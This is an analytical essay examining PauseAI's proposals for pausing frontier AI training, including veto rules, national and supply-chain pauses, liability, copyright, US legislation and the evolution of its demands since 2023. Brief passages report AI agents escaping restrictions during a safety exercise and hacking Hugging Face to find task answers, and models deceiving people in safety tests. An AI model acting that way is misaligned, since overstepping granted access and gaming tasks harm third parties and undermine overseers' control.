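PauseAI gives no figure for "sufficiently large". If a veto required more than a third of the UN's 193 members, 65 countries could block a deployment, and the 65 smallest have about 1% of the world's population. If it required countries with more than a third of the world's population, China and India could block one together. Either rule would spread power more widely than the American and Chinese vetoes described in MIRI's *Summary*.

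A veto protects countries from having a system forced on them, but it doesn't make the decision democratic in the usual sense. Many governments in a coalition would not be democracies, and their citizens would have no say. A veto also favours doing nothing. If one group of countries vetoed any system with liberal values and another vetoed any system without them, nobody could deploy a superintelligence even after the technical problem was solved. PauseAI might accept that outcome, since it would prefer no superintelligence to one that much of the world opposed.

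Enforcement may be a bigger problem. By the time of the vote, the system would already exist, and a company or government with a working superintelligence might be able to ignore the result. The 2024 and 2025 proposals are safer because they require democratic control over building the system as well as deploying it. A veto would be much easier to enforce before training, when the agency could still withhold the chips.

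Whoever judges whether the conditions have been met would also become a target for lobbying. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one reader passed on the worry that AI companies might set up a sham self-regulation body and get it a seat on the panel that decides which research to allow. They could then block everyone else's research and continue their own in the name of safety. The reader cited as a precedent the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American agency meant to restrain the railroads, which may have ended up helping them suppress competition. PauseAI replied that the threat was real, and that a clear demand and careful policy drafting would make any tampering obvious.

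Another reason for PauseAI to settle on one standard is that some of its four are easier to fake than others. A "good enough consensus" is the easiest to reach but also the easiest to manufacture, because companies employ many of the experts whose opinions would count. A proof would be much harder to fake, although a company could still base it on convenient assumptions.

### If nobody solves the problem

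PauseAI accepts that the pause might be permanent, because the alignment problem (getting an AI system to do what people intend) may be unsolvable. In that case, PauseAI writes in its 2024 and 2025 proposals, "we should never allow training of such systems". PauseAI hopes the pause will end and calls it "temporary" in the 2025 version, but the treaty would not guarantee an end.

Nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. Some people think Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules one out. The theorem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as the engineers behind the Mars lander did. Developers might have to design AI systems to make such proofs possible, instead of trying to prove things about whatever system training produces.

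Governments would also struggle to tell an unsolvable problem from one that is taking a long time. After 30 years without a solution, some would want to keep waiting and others would conclude that none was coming. PauseAI's rule avoids this dispute because training would stay illegal in both cases unless developers showed that it was safe.

The benefits lost to a permanent pause depend on where the threshold is. A permanent ban on superintelligence would still leave room for decades of improvement in ordinary AI. At PauseAI's current limits, a permanent pause would also ban new general models that do only slightly better than GPT-4 on an exam, including some that run on a laptop. PauseAI applies the same rule to both, although its case for a permanent ban is much stronger for superintelligence than for those models.

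PauseAI is counting partly on research runs approved by the agency to avoid a permanent halt. If those did not lead to a solution, people could try "to augment our intelligence via other technologies", hoping that smarter people would find one. PauseAI does not name the technologies or estimate how long they would take.

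## What does PauseAI ask of single countries before a treaty exists?

A treaty could take years to negotiate, so PauseAI also asks for measures that one country could take alone. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI writes that individual countries "can and should" pause "right now". It singles out the United States, "or California, specifically", because nearly all the leading AI companies are there. It also wants countries to ban training AI on copyrighted material and to hold developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. PauseAI kept all three demands in the February 2025 version.

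### A pause in one country

PauseAI's statements about national pauses seem to contradict each other. Its feasibility page claims that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would be enough to halt cutting-edge work. But *Building the Pause Button* says PauseAI does "not expect any single country to be able to implement a Pause", and its *Theory of Change* states the same expectation. PauseAI's page about how a pause might go wrong lists national pauses among the risks, warning that one could be worse than no pause if it let "potentially worse actors" reach artificial general intelligence first.

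Most of these statements are compatible. PauseAI can think a country should pause without expecting it to, and a pause can halt frontier work for a while and then fail. The most coherent reading is that a national pause is a first step that cannot last on its own. The proposal supports this reading, since PauseAI doubts that any country would pause alone "for a long time".

PauseAI's call for the United States to pause right now contradicts what da Rui and Fournes wrote in mid-2026, that PauseAI's demand is a binding international treaty, "never a unilateral pause". They were explaining how to stop the public from hearing the campaign's message as "West pauses, China wins", so they may have been thinking more about communication than policy. But their statement is more recent and comes from PauseAI's chief executive, so it is probably the better guide to what the campaign wants today.

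PauseAI does not specify how long a country should pause alone. Read literally, its proposal would have the United States stop until developers know how to build AI safely, whatever China did. A government would be more likely to announce a pause for a fixed period and extend it only if its rivals joined. The Soviet Union tried something similar with nuclear tests. It stopped testing in August 1985, invited the United States to do the same, and extended its pause several times. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

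### How far behind is China?

The value of an American pause depends heavily on how long other countries would need to catch up. PauseAI's claim that China is "pretty far behind" dates from about 2024. Donald Trump made a similar claim at the United Nations in September 2026, but used it to argue for racing. He said the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

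By late 2026, the best Chinese models were only months behind the strongest released American ones, much as Scher and colleagues had estimated in 2025. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their true lead is probably somewhat longer. Chinese companies might also progress more slowly without new American models to learn from. But a pause would give American researchers and investors a reason to move abroad. Even with a longer lead and slower Chinese progress, an American pause is not likely to hold back the frontier for more than a year or two.

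PauseAI's own thresholds weaken its claim further, because Huawei, Moonshot and DeepSeek have already trained models that cross at least one of them. An American ban could temporarily halt progress beyond today's best models, but it would not stop anyone in China from training the kind of model the treaty would prohibit.

### Could California do it alone?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, but much of their computing takes place in other states, so a law that applied only to data centers in California would miss many of the largest training runs. The state could instead regulate every company that does business there, though the companies would challenge this in court.

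California's record suggests that a law pausing AI training would be very difficult to pass. In 2024 its legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut their models down. The leading AI companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a weaker law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

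The federal government could also stop a state from acting. In 2025 Congress considered a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* argued that the clause would probably breach the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

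### A pause through the supply chain

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes another way for a country to act alone, a "unilateral supply-chain pause". PauseAI argues that the whole industry would pause if Nvidia, TSMC or ASML did, so its members should lobby these companies and the governments with power over them.

Blocking exports of chipmaking machines would have a big advantage over an ordinary national pause. A US training ban would restrain only American companies, but the Netherlands could slow everyone who depends on ASML's machines by stopping their sale. A country could do this without a frontier developer of its own, though it would lose exports and probably come under heavy pressure from Washington.

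A supply-chain pause would limit how fast computing power grows, but companies could go on training with the chips they already have, so "pause" is too strong a word. Governments would still need a treaty to limit what companies do with those chips.

### Liability for crimes

PauseAI wants to make developers liable because liability would give them "more incentives to make sure their models are safe". It would slow development by making hasty releases expensive.

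Suppose a company expects to earn $500 million from releasing a model now, and there is a 2% chance that criminals will use it in an attack that does $50 billion of damage. If the company has to pay for the damage, the expected cost is $1 billion, so the company would do better to wait and add safeguards. If the victims bear the loss, the company has a financial reason to go ahead.

The incentive fails when the damage is greater than the company can pay. If the same company is worth only $10 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is $200 million and releasing the model is profitable again. Liability therefore works best for medium-sized harms such as fraud and hacking. It does little to prevent human extinction, the disaster PauseAI fears most, because nobody would be left to sue. Governments could strengthen the incentive by requiring developers to buy insurance, but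 PauseAI does not propose this.

PauseAI also leaves the rule vague. "Liable" could mean that the developer must compensate victims or that it faces criminal punishment. The rule could cover every crime committed with a model or only cases where the developer was careless. If a developer had to pay for every scam email written with its model, few companies could afford to offer a chatbot. Companies that let people download their models would be especially exposed, since they cannot withdraw a model after release.

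PauseAI's wording covers crimes committed "using" AI systems. It is also unclear whether that includes an AI system that breaks into a computer when nobody has asked it to. Such a case came to light in July 2026. More than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their restrictions during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their task, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

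Existing laws do only a small part of what PauseAI wants. The European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The EU's new rules on defective products cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent, but a model is not necessarily defective just because it helps a criminal. Since January 2026, developers sued in California have been unable to defend themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but this does not make them responsible for their users' crimes.

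### Copyright

PauseAI argues for a ban on training on copyrighted material, saying it would help with copyright problems, slow the growth of inequality and slow progress towards superintelligence. Developers of language models need trillions of words of training text, and most text from recent decades is under copyright.

There is some evidence of what developers could do without using copyrighted text without permission. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, a collection of text that is out of copyright or that its owners allow anyone to use. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion tokens of it, and these performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, both from 2023.

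Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 2 trillion tokens would suit a model with 100 billion parameters. Training it would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eighth of PauseAI's limit. A strict ban could therefore hold back large models considerably. But developers could collect more free text, generate text with existing models, and improve models through reinforcement learning, which needs much less text.

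Taken literally, the ban would cover text that a company had paid to use or had written itself. It would also apply to narrow AI, which PauseAI wants to leave alone. PauseAI presumably means to ban only training without permission, but the richest companies could then buy permission and continue. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and it raised $13 billion from investors that same month. A university or a small company could not pay such sums, so the rule might leave frontier training to the companies already doing it. The rule would do little to reduce inequality, except by getting authors paid.

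American courts moved away from a ban in 2025. In June two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was "fair use", a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. But Judge William Alsup also held that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated copies, which led to the settlement. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books, and he thought better-prepared authors would often win. In February a judge in Delaware had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which used a competitor's legal summaries to build its own search tool.

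European law is stricter. Copyright owners can opt out of having their work used for commercial training, and since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to respect these opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics. These were all first rulings that higher courts could overturn, and none of them banned training on copyrighted material in general.

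A ban in one country would also be easy to avoid, since a developer could train its model in Japan, where the law allows most training on copyrighted work. The ban would have to cover the sale of models as well as their training.

### What the national groups ask for

PauseAI's European groups mainly try to persuade their governments to start treaty talks. None of the campaigns described here demands a national pause. Germany has little frontier training to stop, but France has Mistral and Britain has Google DeepMind.

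At its rally in Berlin on 1 November 2026, PauseAI Deutschland called on Germany to open negotiations on an AI agreement with other EU states and partners such as Britain. It wants the government to pursue this through the foreign minister, Johann Wadephul. The group argued that German leaders had already accepted much of the case for an agreement. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had signed a declaration on controlling frontier AI at the United Nations in September, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had proposed an international supervisor modelled on the IAEA. The group also noted that a cross-party bill to ban superintelligence had been before the British House of Commons since 8 September, while the Bundestag had nothing similar.

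In France, Pause IA called its 14 November march to demand an international treaty to stop the AI race, Boero reported. It also asked candidates in the 2026 municipal elections to sign pledges on AI safety, though mayors have no power over training runs. In Brussels, PauseAI demonstrated outside the European Parliament on 23 February 2026 to urge the EU to open negotiations for a global treaty.

The British group combines the same long-term goal with much smaller national measures. In the first half of 2026 it launched a campaign for an AI Liability Bill, which *One year of PauseAI UK* describes as the most useful law Britain could realistically pass in the short term. It was also seeking amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including one that would create a way to inform the UK AI Security Institute about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. This amendment would not slow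 AI training, but the group thought it would be cheap and could have an impact.

### What PauseAI US asks for

PauseAI US, the separate American organisation, also puts a treaty first. At a conference in Washington in 2026, it trained volunteers to lobby Congress, as a participant from MIRI's staff described in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*. The volunteers were to begin by asking each office to support a global treaty halting frontier AI development and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. They could then offer a compromise, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment. The bill has been stuck in the Senate's commerce committee, so volunteers asked the committee's members to push for a vote.

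Felix De Simone, the group's organising director, wrote that PauseAI US emphasises a treaty because other American organisations concentrate on domestic regulation. He argued that it can add most by convincing Congress that international cooperation is possible, which would also weaken the argument that the United States must build AGI first to beat China. Connor Leahy, a guest speaker at the conference, recalled telling a hostile congressional staffer that "a unilateral pause would be dumb" and that the United States should negotiate as it did in the Cold War.

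In a call for local leaders, PauseAI US also supported federal and state measures to "enact safeguards into frontier AI development", a milder demand than a Californian pause.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill closest to PauseAI's national demand came from Sanders and Casar, who announced it on 3 September 2026. They released it on 23 September, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had admitted that their AI systems had hacked into other companies. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

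A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would review companies' plans before they developed advanced AI and would have to approve each system before public release. The department would also monitor systems throughout their lives and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

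| | PauseAI's 2024 and 2025 proposals | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Where a pause would apply | Worldwide, though countries should start now | United States |
| When it would end | When people can build the systems safely and control them democratically | When a federal regulator and its safety rules are in place |
| Superintelligence | Allowed if it is safe and under democratic control | Banned permanently |
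| Approval before release | By an international agency | By a federal department |
| International agreement | The main goal | The government must seek one |

The bill is less demanding than PauseAI about ending the pause, but the gap is smaller when the bill is compared with PauseAI's federation charter, which calls for a pause only until "binding international safety standards are in place" (PauseAI, 2026).

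In other respects the bill is stricter. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and the best models already match specialists at many kinds of work. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons. Language models have deceived people in safety tests, so a strict regulator might ban some that are already on sale. But Roll Call reported that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

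The main objection to the ban is that it would give China a strategic advantage without removing the danger, as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued on the day of the announcement (ITIF, 2026). PauseAI itself raises this objection to national pauses. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. His reply is a good argument for mandatory rules, but it does not answer the concern about China.

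To address that concern, the sponsors would seek international agreements and use export controls. Sanders also urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Those negotiations would have to move quickly. The last comparable American regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it. If the new department took as long and then needed time to write its rules, the pause could easily outlast the American lead over China.

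Roll Call's report on the bill's release quotes another campaign group, the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". It does not quote PauseAI or PauseAI US. PauseAI could support the bill as the immediate American pause it called for in 2024 and 2025, and the bill's requirement to seek agreements abroad makes this easier. But under da Rui and Fournes's rule of never asking for a unilateral pause, PauseAI would have to insist that the domestic pause depend on those agreements, a condition the sponsors have not proposed.

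## How have the demands changed since 2023?

Since May 2023 PauseAI has wanted governments to stop companies from training frontier models until certain conditions hold. Much of the wording around this demand has changed. PauseAI has redefined which models the ban would cover and which countries matter most, and it has lost faith in summits, though its original goal was to get a government to host one.

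PauseAI edits its web pages in place, so one page can contain sentences from different years. The proposal has a version date, but some of its text can be older than that date. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI mentions the summit of autumn 2023 and adds that "two more summits have been announced", which it probably wrote before the Seoul summit in May 2024.

The fullest statement of the 2023 demand is an article from that summer by Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, and Meindertsma. The 2023 column below combines this article with PauseAI's press releases. A dash marks a point that the published extracts from the April 2026 version do not cover.

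| | 2023 | 9 October 2024 | 4 February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline demand | No training of models likely to exceed GPT-4; by November, an "immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier research and development | A pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | A "temporary pause" on training "the most powerful general AI systems" | The 2025 wording was still on PauseAI's site early in the year |
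| Capability test | Abilities likely to exceed GPT-4's, judged by training compute | Abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's, alongside limits on size and compute | An expected MMLU score above 86%, alongside the same limits | – |
| Who must sign | The United States and Britain pause first; a treaty follows, and needs China in the medium term | All UN member states | The United States and China are "crucial"; buy-in from all countries | – |
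| Role of summits | PauseAI's first aim, and the place to sign a treaty | The place to agree a treaty | Their goal should still be a treaty, but it needs a new process | – |
| Agency | An international AI agency "would help" | Similar to the IAEA; approves large training runs and deployments | The same | Now called the AI Safety Agency, "inspired by" the IAEA |
| Veto rules | None | None | No single country can veto the treaty process | A large enough coalition of countries can veto a deployment |

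### Asking for a summit

PauseAI's first three protests had slightly different aims. For the one at Google DeepMind on 19 May 2023, PauseAI (2023) planned to call for a moratorium on AGI development. A day later, in PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023), the organisers wanted an international AI safety summit for policymakers and the public. In Brussels on 23 May, PauseAI asked governments, and the EU in particular, to hold a summit and to pause AI development "until we are sufficiently prepared", a looser condition than any in the later proposals. The pause would give people time to write laws, work on alignment and adjust to the technology.

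A summit was a sensible first goal for a new group with no money, because a summit needs only one government willing to host it, while a pause needs several rival governments to agree.

On 7 June, Britain announced that it would do so. PauseAI later wrote that this came "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest", but according to its own list of protests, the first began on 19 May, only 19 days earlier. The figure fits better if PauseAI was counting from 5 May, when, according to its FAQ, it announced its first protest, 33 days before the British announcement.

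PauseAI implies, without quite claiming, that its protests led to the summit, but its only evidence is the timing. Other events were pushing the British government the same way. The government had promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, before PauseAI held any protest. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected AI scientists, announced that he had left Google, and warned about the risks of AI. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and six days later all three signed a public statement that AI could cause human extinction. PauseAI had fewer than 300 members at the time. Its protests may have helped a little, but nobody has shown that they did.

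The announcement may have surprised the group. PauseAI protested in Parliament Square the next day, 8 June, and still describes that event on its website as a demand for "a summit to pause AI development".

### From a summit to a pause

PauseAI expanded its demands once a summit was scheduled. In a press release for a protest on 29 June, it urged Sunak to pause the development of more dangerous systems in Britain before the summit met (PauseAI, 2023). Protesters argued that a global pause was "far more likely if we implement a national one first", and that even a British and American pause lasting only until the summit would be a huge step. They were also unhappy that Sunak wanted the new taskforce to speed up Britain's AI capability as well as make AI safer.

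Barten and Meindertsma also wanted national pauses first and a treaty afterwards. The United States and Britain could pause "on very short notice" because the leading laboratories were there, and the two thought the autumn summit would be a fitting moment to sign the treaty. The pause would cover any model likely to exceed GPT-4, the same threshold the Future of Life Institute had used in its open letter that March.

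In July 2023 PauseAI sought a pause through the United Nations. The Security Council was about to hold its first session on AI, chaired by the British foreign secretary, and PauseAI (2023) called it "the first moment where a global Pause could be decided upon". Such a decision was never likely. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation* (2023) describes the session as a "briefing", and any of the council's five permanent members could have vetoed a binding decision. By February 2025 PauseAI was asking for a process that no single country could veto.

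By autumn PauseAI was talking more about superintelligence. For protests on 21 October in eight countries, PauseAI (2023) made separate demands of three groups. It wanted policymakers to ban companies from building a superintelligence, with rules that apply before training starts, because the spread of a dangerous ability is hard to control once that ability exists. It wanted companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, and people invited to the summit to put safety ahead of economic growth.

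On 1 November, outside the summit at Bletchley Park, PauseAI (2023) called for "an immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI research and development". It saw the pause as urgent partly because the average prediction for the first human-level AI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, had moved to 2026. The summit's organiser, Matt Clifford, had already said that a pause would be "premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls".

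PauseAI later changed its description of the pause from "indefinite" to "temporary". Its website already used "temporary" when the pause still applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so the change came before the February 2025 rewrite. PauseAI used both words to mean a pause that ends when a condition is met. "Temporary" is more acceptable to people who worry that a pause would never end, but it implies that the pause will end, and PauseAI accepts that the condition might never be met.

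### What the summits produced

In early 2024, PauseAI still hoped that the next AI safety summits would produce a binding treaty. In *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*, it called the Bletchley Declaration "an important first step, yet it is far from enough" and proposed an agenda. Delegates would cover neural networks and language models, then the alignment problem, then policy, before negotiating the treaty. The group also suggested requiring them to study AI safety before they came. PauseAI seems to have assumed that leaders who understood the danger would act on it.

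On that page, the treaty would pause AI development "until the risks are better understood". In its FAQ from the same period, PauseAI called for a ban until people knew how to build "provably safe AI". A government could meet the first condition by funding a few years of research, but the second might take decades or prove impossible. PauseAI had therefore not settled how strict its demand was in early 2024.

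The Seoul summit disappointed PauseAI. For months the group knew only that it would be a "virtual mini summit", and some ministers were not planning to attend. On 13 May 2024 PauseAI protested in thirteen countries to urge ministers to attend and start treaty negotiations. The summit produced only voluntary promises from companies and a joint statement. PauseAI complained that companies had ignored earlier voluntary commitments, but it later used the new ones to criticize Google DeepMind. In June 2025 it held its biggest protest up to then outside the company's London office, accusing it of breaking its safety commitments.

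PauseAI based its hopes for summits on two environmental treaties, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on long-lasting pollutants. Diplomats had negotiated both for years before governments met to sign them. Governments at the AI summits had no draft treaty to sign, and most had not agreed that they wanted one.

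In November 2024 the United States hosted a network of AI safety institutes from nine countries and the EU in San Francisco. PauseAI called China's absence from the network a missed opportunity. France, which had agreed at Bletchley to host the next major summit, postponed it to February 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit and made safety one of five themes. The summit's organiser, Anne Bouverot, compared worries about AI safety with the fear of the Y2K computer bug. In autumn 2024 PauseAI thought it "increasingly unlikely" that the Paris summit would lead to the regulation it wanted.

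PauseAI had given up on the usual kind of summit before the Paris one took place. In its new proposal, dated 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit opened, PauseAI wrote that there had already been "three AI safety summits" and that none had produced anything legally binding. Only Bletchley and Seoul had happened by then, so PauseAI was either including the San Francisco meeting or counting Paris in advance. None of these four meetings produced a legally binding agreement.

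The Paris summit then went much as PauseAI had predicted. The PauseAI Global petition *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark's remark that "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". The AI Now Institute, which is mainly concerned with the power of technology companies and has no stake in a pause, also describes a move away from safety. According to its *Reframing Impact*, the original idea of a "safety" summit "has diluted over time", first to action and then to impact.

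### The rewrite of February 2025

PauseAI explained only one of its changes in 2025. It said it wanted a new treaty process because summits had failed and normal negotiations take years.

The headline demand no longer mentions GPT-4. In 2023, "more powerful than GPT-4" meant more powerful than anything on the market. By early 2025 many companies had passed GPT-4, and the old slogan would have sounded like a demand to go back two years. The new wording, "the most powerful general AI systems", will not go out of date in the same way.

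PauseAI changed the name but left the threshold at about GPT-4's level. The headline now suggests a limit at the current frontier, while the definition below it still bans models at the level of 2023. PauseAI was more candid about this in its October 2024 text.

PauseAI had also dropped Barten and Meindertsma's 2023 idea of lowering the compute limit as algorithms became more efficient. The limit is fixed in the 2024 and 2025 versions. The idea remains in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 paper by Al Ramiah, Meindertsma and others, which recommends an expert panel to lower the limit.

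The countries PauseAI focused on also changed. In 2023 they were the United States and Britain. The October 2024 version required every UN member to sign, and the February 2025 version put the United States and China first, a more realistic pair than the original. PauseAI may have been reacting to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had alarmed American investors about a week before the new version. It may also have noticed that Britain, despite its interest in safety, had neither the largest companies nor much power over the chips.

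### Two vetoes

The February 2025 text seems to have stayed unchanged for more than a year. A copy of PauseAI's website that lists a London march on 28 February 2026 still uses the 2025 wording for the proposal, and the next known version dates from April.

In 2025, PauseAI proposed that no single country should be able to stop the treaty. Its 2026 version named the agency and added a power for groups of countries to block the deployment of "a safe superhuman AI system" after the pause. Both rules favour caution, because together they make a pause easier to start and harder to end.

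The April text also shows PauseAI planning further ahead. In 2023 its press releases focused on getting governments to meet. By 2026 it was working out who could object to the instructions and values of a superhuman system that nobody had yet shown to be safe. Barten and Meindertsma had already raised this concern in 2023, when they asked whose values such a system should follow and worried that it might carry out "the wishes of a handful of CEOs".

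### Different demands for different audiences

In February 2026 PauseAI made different requests to three audiences. For the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, it gave people in 13 countries a tool for emailing their policymakers. It asked the policymakers for independent safety evaluations before deployment, international oversight with real enforcement powers, and binding commitments, but not for a pause.

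The accompanying petition, which drew about 3,900 signatures, came a little closer to PauseAI's proposal. It called for "red lines", including a rule on when development must stop, and suggested forbidding, for example, uncontrolled self-improvement and help with biological weapons. Governments would register and supervise large training runs. Companies could keep training larger models until one crossed a red line, whereas PauseAI's proposal would stop them now.

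Red lines were closer to what people in Delhi were prepared to discuss. *THE TALK* (2026), a bulletin from the Indian consumer organisation CUTS, reports that a panel wanted "measurable" red lines and continued work through the UN, "even if a single global treaty remains distant".

In the same month PauseAI demonstrated in Brussels for a global treaty, and on 28 February its British group marched through London with other organisations to the offices of Google and Meta. According to PauseAI (2026), the marchers demanded that chief executives publicly back a pause as a first step towards binding regulation. PauseAI had asked companies for almost exactly the same thing in October 2023. The press release gives the turnout as more than 300, and the summary on PauseAI's site gives about 500.

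PauseAI also started pressuring the supply chain. In December 2025 it protested in Amsterdam to urge ASML and the Dutch government to stop supplying companies developing superintelligence.

### The pause as an instrument

The mid-2026 post by da Rui and Fournes helps to explain why the demand varies so much. If the pause is only a way to prevent a catastrophe, PauseAI can campaign for weaker measures when those have a better chance. Da Rui and Fournes describe the supporters they are organising as useful for "any serious safety policy, not just a pause".

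On its *Theory of Change* page, which was online before the 2025 rewrite, PauseAI says the core problem in politics is a lack of information and of emotional understanding. That is why the agenda for Seoul included lessons on neural networks. Da Rui and Fournes think information is not enough. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing and more or less believes it, but does nothing because none of her voters are asking her to. They say something similar happened at their Brussels conference in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

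In their view a pause needs five things:

- a public mandate, so that signing a treaty helps a politician's career
- agreement among experts and other influential people that pausing is the responsible choice
- enough political will in several major powers
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
- an organisation able to turn a sudden crisis into political action

They think PauseAI can help with the first, third and fifth. They leave the framework mostly to policy organisations such as MIRI and ControlAI, a group that briefs politicians on extinction risk.

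This is a retreat from 2023, when PauseAI told reporters it had "concrete agenda suggestions and policy proposals" for the Bletchley summit. The retreat is probably wise for an organisation with a few paid staff. But PauseAI still publishes a proposal with numerical limits, an agency and voting rules, and readers will reasonably take it as the group's policy.

In their post, Da Rui and Fournes were also appealing to donors in the AI safety community. Many of these donors doubt that a pause is achievable, and calling it an instrument is a good way to reassure them. PauseAI gives the public a firmer message. On an undated flyer, probably from late 2023, it answered the objection that a pause is impossible with "Maybe" and "We should still try". Da Rui and Fournes now call that objection a self-fulfilling belief, because people who think nobody can stop the race do not try to stop it.

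## Could a pause make things worse?

Some of the people who worry most about AI think a pause would add to the danger. Much of the argument dates from September 2023, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good they can, held a debate on pausing AI. According to *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, all the participants thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it could work and whether it would help. Nobody defended the six-month pause proposed in an open letter that spring, although many participants had signed the letter.

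PauseAI answers most of the objections to a pause on its page about how one might go wrong, but its answers tend to assume that governments adopt the whole treaty. On the same page, PauseAI says it expects politics to produce a compromise, which it admits "might end up being worse than having no pause at all". Its examples are a national pause and a poorly enforced international one. Answers that assume the full treaty therefore don't cover the outcome PauseAI expects.

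### Hardware overhang

Chips would keep improving during a pause. Belrose (2023) pointed out in *AI pause will likely backfire* that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause (four doublings) and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause (eight doublings). If governments lifted the pause all at once, companies could immediately use this stored-up computing power, known as a hardware overhang.

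Belrose, an AI researcher, thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in ability. When progress is gradual, researchers can find mistakes in a model only slightly stronger than the last one and use AI systems they have already tested to check it, but a jump takes away both advantages.

A 16-fold gain is smaller than the rise in training compute between GPT-4 and Grok-3, which was about 22-fold in roughly two years and came mostly from higher spending. After a pause, companies could both spend more and use better chips. A company that spent ten times as much on chips 16 times as good could start with a run 160 times as large as its last run before the pause, with no models in between to learn from.

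PauseAI would also limit progress in chips, and it would not let training resume until people know how to build safe AI, even on better hardware. This condition addresses the overhang if the pause ends as planned, because a 160-fold jump would not matter if developers had a method that kept AI safe at any level of ability. But the overhang is most dangerous when a pause ends for some other reason, such as a change of government or a rival catching up. Belrose expected the decision to end a pause to become a "culture war issue" with little connection to the state of safety research.

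Limits on chips would help even if the pause collapsed. They would also slow down phones and scientific computers, so a compromise would probably drop them. A less disruptive precaution would be to raise the training limit in stages. Four doublings, with time for testing after each, would spread a 16-fold increase over four generations of models. Belrose accepts that gradual lifting would help but doubts that governments would manage it. PauseAI's proposal has no schedule for this, but adding one would be easy.

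PauseAI also mentions "strong arguments" that an overhang is unlikely. AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. A commenter on that work warned that history may be a poor guide, because progress in a technology usually depends on research into it, while AI may depend mainly on computing power, which gets cheaper during a pause. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026), by an advocate of pausing, argues instead that the speed-up from AI doing its own research will be much larger than any gain from accumulated hardware. That may be right, but if a pause collapsed, both effects could still occur at once.

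### A pause that only some people obey

Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2023 that the world would pause if it were up to him. He was much less sure about campaigning for a pause, because he feared the result would be a partial one. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A ban might stop large training runs but not progress in chips and algorithms. If the rules depended on trust, careful people would obey them while careless people continued the work.

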